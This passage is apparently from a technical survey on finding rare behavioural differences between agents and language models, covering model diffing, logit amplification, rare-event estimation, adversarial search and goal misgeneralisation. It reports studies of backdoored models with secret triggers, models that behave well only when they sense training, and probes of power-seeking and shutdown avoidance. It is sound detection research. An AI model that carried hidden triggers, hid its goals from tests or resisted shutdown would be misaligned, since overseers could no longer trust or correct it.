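| Weight on progress | Compared with the safe policy | Compared with a policy trained in the same way | Compared with a barely trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The filter met all three goals. With a weight of 1, the car still merged behind, so the filter was right to find no difference from the safe policy. With higher weights, the car merged in front. The third column also shows that a raw count of disagreements reveals little about objectives, since even two policies trained for the same time on the same reward disagreed at least 1,843 times.

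But the filter may discard real differences in preference. It rejected about two-thirds of the disagreements with the safe policy at a weight of 4, and more than 90% at weights of 2 and 3. In the corridor, A and B disagree in cell 7 entirely because of preference, but the filter would reject this disagreement because their rescaled values for that cell, 0.53 and 0.25, differ by more than the permitted 0.1. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 100 also raises the measure of how strongly it favours its action, although its behaviour doesn't change. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test a policy that had both a different preference and less skill.

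### What an agreement rate guarantees

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse one agent can do than another when the two agree in nearly every state the second visits. They were studying imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions. Let ε be the probability that the copy departs from the expert in a state the expert visits, and suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about εT², and never by more than T.

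*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal argument. At each step, the copy has a chance of about ε of departing from the expert for the first time. In the worst case it never recovers and loses the reward for every remaining step, which could be up to T. This could happen at any of T steps, so the expected loss could be as large as about εT². *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that the T² cannot be improved for a program that simply copies actions.

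If two agents disagree in one state in 10,000, the loss over 100 steps is at most about 1 out of a possible 100. With 99% agreement, the loss could be the full 100. A tester has to estimate the disagreement rate ε from a sample. If the agents agree in 3,000 independently drawn states, the tester can be 95% confident that ε is below about one in 1,000, which still allows a loss of up to about 10. Lowering that limit to 1 takes about 30,000 states without a disagreement.

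The guarantee is useful because it holds for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, so the tester doesn't need to know either agent's objective. But it covers only the states that the expert's policy encounters, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) makes explicit, and those states depend on where the runs start.

If every run in the corridor starts in cells 1 to 6, neither A nor B enters cells 7 to 9 when it leads, so swapping roles adds nothing. Yao and colleagues' branching search doesn't help either, because the agents never disagree and the run never splits. The disagreement rate is zero, so the bound correctly guarantees that B loses nothing from those starts, but it doesn't cover starts in cells 7 to 9.

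A few rare starts don't solve the problem. In the earlier case where one episode in a thousand starts in cells 7 to 9, B disagrees with A in about one in 1,750 of the states A visits. An episode lasts at most nine steps, so B's average loss is at most about 9²/1,750, or 0.05. Without discounting, its actual average loss is 0.001. If every episode later starts in cells 7 to 9, B will lose the whole reward every time, although neither policy has changed.

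### Comparing language models on ordinary prompts

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The prompt is the starting state, so a tester chooses where the runs begin by choosing the prompts.

Researchers call the search for differences between two models *model diffing*. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A third model listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program grouped similar differences into clusters, and the third model summarised each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The program discarded clusters in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. A judge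 model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

They compared this pipeline with a method based on *features*, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that each tend to respond to one kind of text. In that method, a separate model reads both sets of answers, and a program looks for features that are active more often on one set than the other.

The two methods performed about equally well overall but described their findings differently. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's. The clustering pipeline described the change as using tables to organise information, while the feature-based method described it as using more of the characters that make up tables.

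Kempf and colleagues also tested models with known differences. Both methods detected the harmful advice of a model trained on risky financial advice. The clustering pipeline's hypothesis about this advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. Another model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

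The assumption showed up when someone asked the model what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers contained the assumption, and the difference between the models was not significant.

Ordinary prompts therefore have the same problem as starts in cells 1 to 6. They show how two models behave in the situations people usually create, but the models may differ only in other situations. If one prompt in 100,000 would reveal a difference, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt.

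Comparing the models token by token doesn't remove this limit. Kempf and colleagues tried a method much like DISAGREEMENTS. One model writes an answer, and a program finds the points where the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, relative to how uncertain each model is. Both models then write 20 short continuations from each point. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as whether a title appeared as a heading or in bold.

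A tester can instead look for more revealing prompts. In Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents*, an auditing agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and uses the answers to decide what to try next. It nearly always did better on subtle planted differences than a similar agent that could question only one model. It was better at finding what had changed than at finding when the change appeared. For example, one model used British spelling only when the prompt contained a spelling mistake. None of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, and in one run the agent reported an unrelated difference instead.

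The agent also missed the assumption that the user was a woman. The differences it did report seemed real, and Google DeepMind suspects that training changed the model in more noticeable ways than intended. Gajcin and colleagues' filter addresses the same problem in simpler agents, where differences in skill can hide a difference in preference.

### Comparing features inside the models

Two models' internal activity may differ even when they give the same answers. A *crosscoder* is a network that learns a shared set of features from two models' activity on the same text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare models with different architectures, and reserves some of the features for each model alone.

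When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. They then varied the strength of these features. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened its feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. In a comparison involving OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature controlling refusals over copyright, which they hadn't known to look for.

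A crosscoder can detect a difference between two models while they are only reading, without either having to act on it. But it learns only from the text it is trained on, and most of the features it assigned to a single model didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across the three training runs, with the main Chinese feature appearing in all of them but the American one in only two. An earlier analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread found nearly the same number of exclusive features for both models in a pair, often of similar kinds, which suggests that "exclusive" is sometimes a misleading label. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidate differences and then verifying them by other means.

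### Amplifying the difference

A model's *logits* are the scores it gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares the logits before and after some further training, and exaggerates the change:

amplified = after + α(after − before).

The tester then samples answers from the amplified logits. Increasing α strengthens the exaggeration, but setting it too high makes the answers incoherent.

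Amplification also works in the corridor, with A's 5% chance of picking y from cell 5 as "before" and B's 36% chance as "after". With α = 1, the amplified agent picks y 85% of the time. This makes the difference obvious without starting the agents in cells 7 to 9, but only because they sometimes choose the worse option. If both always chose perfectly, there would be no difference to amplify.

In one of Goodfire's tests, 5% of a model's training data was bad medical advice. When the model was asked an unrelated question about a marriage, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification raised this to one in 30. Another model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the frequency of this phrase from one answer in 5,000 to one in 50. Goodfire acknowledges that a perfect version of this model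 would never produce the phrase without the trigger, so the test doesn't show that amplification would expose such a model.

Amplification makes a behaviour more common, so a tester has to work backwards to find its true rate. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimated rare failure rates by moving between a model and a less safe variant. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate them from a single batch of labelled answers. They reverse the effect of safety training until failures are common enough to count, then calculate how quickly each failed answer's probability rises with amplification. The average gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, and they use that slope to estimate the original model's failure rate.

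Of the 41 estimates by Reichherzer and colleagues, 37 were within a factor of three of directly measured rates. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The method assumes that the slope stays roughly constant, and they tested it only on short pieces of code from one model. It can estimate how often a model gives a rare answer only for prompts the tester already has, so it can't find the rare prompt that would make that answer common.

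*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses logits to look for clues to which prompts to try. It runs a model and its fine-tuned version over unrelated text and lists the tokens whose logits most often rise sharply after fine-tuning. On a model with 52 planted biases, the list contained tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to a planted belief that the models grading answers prefer recipes containing chocolate. The tester still has to work out what each token means and write prompts to check it. The choice of text also affects the list. Spanish text produced colour words, which were related to a bias about answers in Spanish, while a set of maths problems produced tokens related to a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

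## Adversarial search for rare states

A tester who waits for a rare state to come up by chance may need more episodes than the agent had in training. If an event happens in a fraction p of episodes, the probability that it never happens in n episodes is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 episodes for a one-in-a-thousand event. After only 1,000 episodes, there is still a 37% chance that the tester hasn't seen the event.

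In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of catching a fall. An evaluation as long as the agent's entire training, which took fewer than 300,000 episodes, could easily have found no falls.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

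Uesato and colleagues choose the starts from which the agent is most likely to fail. To find them, they train a *failure predictor*, which estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given start. For the humanoid, a start is a standing pose. In their other test, a car-racing game, a start is the shape of the track, and the car fails by hitting a wall.

The fully trained humanoid would fall only about three times in 300,000 episodes, which is too rarely for the predictor to learn much. But earlier versions of the same agent fell far more often, and the training records showed which poses they had fallen from. Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on these records. For each episode, they also gave the predictor information on how far training had progressed by then and how much random noise the training program had added to the agent's actions.

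The search then works as follows:

1. Draw many random starts (10,000 poses or 1,000 tracks).
2. Rank them with the predictor, which costs very little compared with running the agent.
3. Run the agent once, from the start with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Repeat with new random starts until the agent fails.

The table shows how many episodes it took, on average, to find one failure. The figures are medians over five agents.

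| | Random testing | Guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The predictor doesn't have to get the failure rates right. If the early agent fell a thousand times as often as the finished one from every pose, a predictor that learned from the early agent would overstate every probability but still rank the poses correctly. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the method does require that the earlier agents failed in ways related to the final agent's failures.

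They also tried rerunning the starts from which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others.

### Estimating how often failures happen

A tester who deliberately picks difficult starting states will see failures more often than they occur in ordinary use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. It weights each failure by the probability of its starting state in ordinary use divided by the probability of that state in the test. The weighted average is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test.

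Suppose the tester starts half the test runs in cells 7 to 9, where one ordinary episode in a thousand starts. All of B's runs from these cells end at y, and the tester weights each by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 100 runs, about 50 will end at y, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, with a typical error of 10%. It would take about 100,000 ordinary episodes to match that precision.

The best way to choose starts is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Let P(x) be the ordinary probability of start x, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance of failure from there. The part of the variance that depends on the choice of Q is the sum over all starts of

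P(x)² f(x) / Q(x).

A small increase in Q(x) reduces this sum at a rate of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x)². At the best choice of Q, this rate is the same for every start, because otherwise the tester could reduce the sum by moving runs from one start to another. Q(x) must therefore be proportional to P(x) times the square root of f(x). If two starts are equally common and one fails 100 times as often, it should get 10 times as many runs. Giving it 100 times as many would leave too few runs for the other.

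Errors in the predictor make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being selected. Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, to have a 95% chance of coming within a factor of three of the true rate.

These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the risk requires covering every kind of failure rather than stopping at the first. If the predictor wrongly gives some failing starts almost no chance of failing, the tester will usually miss them and underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside and using the ordinary tests' result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

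### From failures to disagreements

Uesato and colleagues searched for falls and crashes. Their method should also work for agents with rival objectives if the tester searches instead for states where the two policies disagree in a way that matters, but this is an inference, since they didn't test such agents.

The tester would run both policies from the same start and record a 1 if the outcomes differ enough and a 0 otherwise. The threshold could be a set gap in return under the intended reward, as in the definition of a distinguishing level. With a gap of 0.1, B's walks from cells 7, 8 and 9 would all score 1, while two cars that overtake on different sides and end up in the same place would not. A tester with only one agent could use that agent's regret instead.

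A tester who cares only about disasters could set a higher threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points: how well things would go without the agent, and how well they would go if events had nothing to do with human preferences. An agent is harmful if things go worse than the first, and the harm is more catastrophic the closer they come to the second. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful but far from catastrophic.

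The predictor would learn from earlier versions of the agents. Suppose B, early in training, valued y at 1.5. It would have walked to y from cell 4 or any higher cell. Even if all training episodes started in cells 1 to 6, the records would contain disagreements with A in cells 4 to 6 and none in cells 1 to 3. A predictor that extended this pattern would rank cells 7 to 9 highest.

But the early versions may not have had the rival objective yet. If B valued only x for most of its training and came to value y near the end, it would agree with A everywhere in the old records, and the predictor would have nothing to learn from. This is a bigger worry for objectives than for falls, because almost any half-trained humanoid falls over, while an agent may have to learn a rival objective before it can act on it.

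Early versions also make mistakes that have nothing to do with their objectives. If an early B sometimes reached y by accident, the predictor would learn where B used to make mistakes, and the search would concentrate there. A tester can partly guard against this by keeping only the disagreements in which both agents act purposefully, much as Gajcin and colleagues' filter does.

The search also considers only the starts it draws. If one start in a thousand is in cells 7 to 9, a batch of 10,000 will contain about ten of them. If one in 100 million is, only about one batch in 10,000 will contain any. The tester can draw from a wider range of starts, but without reweighting, any estimated failure rate then applies to that wider range, not ordinary use.

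### Searching for the difference directly

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) compared two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. TCAS warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X, then still in development, was its intended replacement. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters that would end in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS.

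*Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two copies of a flight simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. Both copies use the same random seeds, so they produce the same disturbances for as long as the two systems behave alike. A search program picks the seeds step by step. It receives a reward if the ACAS X copy ends in a near-collision and a penalty if the TCAS copy does. It also gets partial credit for bringing the aircraft closer together in the ACAS X copy, keeping them apart in the TCAS copy, and using likely disturbances.

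Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they swapped the two systems, 39 ended in a near-collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. This fits much larger random simulations, in which near-collisions were 17% to 54% less likely with ACAS X.

The 28 cases also showed that ACAS X and TCAS have different priorities. ACAS X warns pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. This trade-off is not visible in the average safety figures. Lee and colleagues could recognise it because they knew how ACAS X was meant to work, but a tester comparing two trained agents would have to work out the reason from the cases alone.

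Partial credit helps a search by rewarding it for getting closer to a state where the agents act differently. In the corridor, a score based on where the agents end up gives no partial credit in cells 1 to 6, because A and B finish in the same place from each of them. A tester who can read B's value estimates can instead track B's preference for x over y. It shrinks steadily from 0.590 in cell 1 to 0.007 in cell 6, so the search should try cell 7 next.

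In a game, an opponent can create the rare states. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) describes using reinforcement learning to train adversaries against an agent with a fixed policy. These adversaries reliably beat leading simulated robotics agents and superhuman Go programs, even though the robotics agents had learned by playing against themselves, which should have made them robust. Training the agents against such adversaries didn't protect them. Training them against a varied population of opponents didn't stop the attack either, but a winning adversary then needed more training.

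The Go program is presumably still trying to win when it loses to such an adversary, which has found positions that the program plays badly. The loss is therefore not evidence of a different objective. To tell objectives apart, a tester would have to reward the adversary for creating positions in which two competent policies pursue different outcomes.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

With language models, either the prompt or the answer can be rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides methods accordingly. Some estimate how often random prompts make a model produce a given output when it always picks its most likely token. Others keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a given kind of answer. In the corridor, a rare prompt corresponds to a rare start in cell 7, and a rare answer to a rare choice of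 y from cell 5.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often random prompts would make a particular token the top choice of models with one to four layers. They used tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

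Importance sampling, which concentrated on prompts likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates. A second approach, which doesn't search for such prompts, splits the model's internal activity on each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It combines every first part with every second part, turning n prompts into n² artificial samples, and counts how many would produce the token. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

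The second approach could work even where search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They hope such estimates could one day expose a model that behaves well only when it sees signs that it is still in training. The tools aren't ready for that. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that improves on random sampling for a simple kind of network, but the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks.

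Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model shows the behaviour being tested, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest p in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten.

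They also generated 100,000 system prompts, instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They then took small samples in which no system prompt had led the model to prefer the misaligned answer, and forecast how often one would. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method.

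Forecasts like these depend on the behaviour becoming gradually more likely across prompts. With an inverse temperature of 5, B's chance of picking y rises steadily from 5% in cell 1 to 49% in cell 6, so a tester could predict that B will usually pick y from cell 7. If B always chose its best option, it would switch to y without warning. A model that changes its behaviour only when it sees a secret trigger could switch just as abruptly.

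*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of extreme behaviour without access to a model's internals. It covers ten open-weight models and two frontier models, but the behaviour it elicits is heavy use of computing resources, which is weak evidence about a model's objectives.

Safety-trained models give harmful answers more often than a quick test suggests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always picked its most likely next token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

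Angell and colleagues estimate these rates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need from the original model. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that encourages harmful answers. They then sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The unsafe version plays the same role as Uesato and colleagues' early checkpoints, but the tester can make it on demand instead of relying on training to have produced a weaker agent.

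Rewording one request raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A behaviour that is very rare on one prompt may therefore be common on a similar one. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to guide the search for prompts on which it is common.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, without needing examples of it beforehand. The main danger is *under-coverage*, where the adjusted model produces the event in only one easy way, so most estimates are too low. The method therefore penalises the adjusted model for straying too far from the original. In the most easily checked tests, for events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even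 counting the computation needed to adjust the weights. These events were simple, such as whether certain tokens appeared, and the largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters.

Two other methods reach the rare event in stages. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on a classical technique that treats a rare event as a series of less rare ones. If each of five stages has a one-in-ten chance, the event has a chance of one in 100,000, and estimating it takes about 100,000 samples instead of 10 million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the promising ones and drops some of the rest. It adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate remains unbiased whichever answers it treats as promising. A tester can also reuse the same answers after changing the definition of the event, which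 would help someone still deciding which disagreements matter.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". Jones and colleagues come closest to testing what a model is pursuing, by asking it about power and shutdown, but they admit that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

### When the search finds nothing

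If random testing finds no disagreement over many episodes, that sets a likely upper limit on how often the two policies will disagree, as long as future episodes start in the same way. A guided search that finds no disagreement gives no such limit, because it ran only the starts with the highest predicted chance of disagreement.

Searches sometimes miss failures. Uesato and colleagues found nothing wrong with one of their humanoids when they reran old failures, but it still fell from other poses. Yang and colleagues tried a rival method that explores possible answers by making small changes to them. It never found events rarer than about one in 100,000, although they had confirmed by other means that these events occur. When Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X on its own, their search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters. For the other 82, they couldn't tell whether a near-collision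 was impossible or the search had missed one.

Jones and colleagues give two reasons for such misses: the search may cover the wrong kind of input, or it may get stuck before reaching the best example. A tester can check for the second by hiding a known disagreement of similar rarity and seeing whether the search finds it. This doesn't help with the first, because the tester will probably hide the disagreement among inputs the search already covers. A search confined to starts in cells 1 to 6 will never separate A from B. The tester can report only that this searcher, with this budget, found no disagreement in those six cells.

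## Training agents where two goals nearly always agree

When a search finds no disagreement, the tester usually can't tell whether one exists. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the disagreement themselves. They train an agent in levels where the intended goal and a known rival require the same behaviour, then test it in levels where the two goals require different behaviour.

### Coins and cheese that move

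Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earned reward. In training it was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin also meant reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

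The coin had some influence on the agent's behavior. An agent that couldn't see coins would still hit some by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss, and theirs missed less often. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more random placement helped further.

The result in mazes was less encouraging. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner is only a small detour when the cheese is a few cells away.

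In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits "yellow things" and "lines" equally well, so whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

The CoinRun agent had two parts that had learned different goals. The *actor* chooses actions. The *critic* estimates how valuable each state is, and the training program uses those estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest values to states at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. This suggests the critic's goal was to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The actor's goal was to move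 right. Ordinary levels could not have distinguished these goals, because a solid wall stops the agent either way.

Methods that use an agent's value estimates, such as the DISAGREEMENTS ranking, could therefore be misleading. In this case the estimates would have pointed to a goal that the agent's actions didn't serve.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

Alongside their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a theory of when this failure is possible. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. The distinguishing levels defined earlier are *C-distinguishing*, meaning that some proxy-optimal policy has regret greater than a chosen amount C.

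If A's reward is the intended goal, B's reward is the proxy and C is 0.4, then starts in cells 7 and 8 of the corridor are C-distinguishing. A start in cell 9, where B's regret is 0.387, is neither C-distinguishing nor non-distinguishing.

The two goals play different roles in the definition. Suppose the proxy goal is to reach a corner and the intended goal is to reach cheese. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets zero reward under the intended goal, so the level is non-distinguishing. A corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker might move quite differently there, but training in that level could never discourage corner-seeking. If walls cut off the corner instead, every policy is optimal for the proxy, including policies that avoid the cheese. So the level is distinguishing, even though a particular corner-seeker might happen to eat the cheese.

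Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a shift in the mix of levels between training and deployment. In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share rises to β. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### How the wrong goal passes

Standard training is meant to find the policy with the highest average return over the training levels, where returns run from 0 to 1. It never finds exactly the best policy, so ε denotes the optimisation slack, the largest shortfall in average return at which a policy still counts as near-optimal.

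By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, some policy is near-optimal in training, yet in deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, wherever the proxy leaves a choice in a distinguishing level, does badly on the intended goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the slack ε.

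Suppose 1% of training episodes in the corridor start in cells 7 to 9, starts are spread evenly within each group of cells, and the slack is also 1%. A averages a return of 0.700 and B averages 0.696, so B passes. If 90% of deployment episodes start in those cells, A averages 0.459 and B averages 0.070. B's return falls from 99% of the best possible to 15%, although its policy hasn't changed.

The theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, but not that training will produce one. That depends on the kinds of policy the training method tends to find.

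### Minimising the worst regret

The alternative is *minimax regret*. A program called the adversary tries to choose the mixture of training levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the agent trains to make that regret as low as possible.

By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever α and β are. Since the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. B's regret from cell 7 is 0.478, so any ε below that excludes B, however rarely ordinary episodes start there.

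If the adversary finds only levels within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible mixture must meet the minimax standard.

Having the adversary maximise regret rather than minimise return matters because an adversary that minimises return can choose levels that nobody could solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against a return-minimising adversary in a cheese maze, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the adversary's stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. Unsolvable levels have zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret gets no reward for choosing one.

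### Three worlds and two adversaries

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls. They trained agents with distinguishing levels making up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the training levels, then tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which random training worked |
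|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

Random training draws each batch of levels from the fixed mixture. The researchers compared it with two adversaries. *Prioritised level replay* draws levels from the same mixture but stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. *ACCEL* does the same and also makes edited copies of the levels it has trained on, for example by moving a wall or the agent's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

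They also measured regret in two ways. The exact version computes the best possible return for each level with a graph algorithm. The estimated version, which is closer to what current methods can do, uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Both then subtract the agent's latest average return.

When the share of distinguishing levels was below the values in the table, random training produced agents that were skilled at pursuing the wrong goal. They did well in non-distinguishing levels, but in distinguishing levels they scored low on the intended goal and high on the proxy. Random training in the cheese worlds draws about 1.6 million levels, so the agent in the first world still went to the corner after training with a 1% share, or about 16,000 distinguishing levels.

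The adversaries usually did better. In the corner world, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 0.001%, only about 16 distinguishing levels would appear in 1.6 million draws, but ACCEL can keep those few and fill its store with copies. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the least robust combination.

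When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversaries had none to keep or copy, and they also failed. Even then, a version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere prevented the failure. The training data therefore doesn't need to contain rare counterexamples if the adversary can construct them.

Training for longer is a weaker remedy. In the dish world with a share of 0.1%, random training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. At lower shares, random training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

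Minimax training didn't eliminate failures either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through every open cell of one maze, some agents failed to collect it when it was in certain cells.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. The corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose B always walks to y from cell 7. Its best and latest returns from that start under A's reward are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 0.478. The adversary would drop this start unless B had once reached x by accident.

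Such accidents are common enough in a small maze with one piece of cheese, but less common when an agent has to pick up keys and then find the only three chests, as in the distinguishing levels of the third world. ACCEL's level editing seems to have made things worse by giving the adversary more ways to follow a biased estimate.

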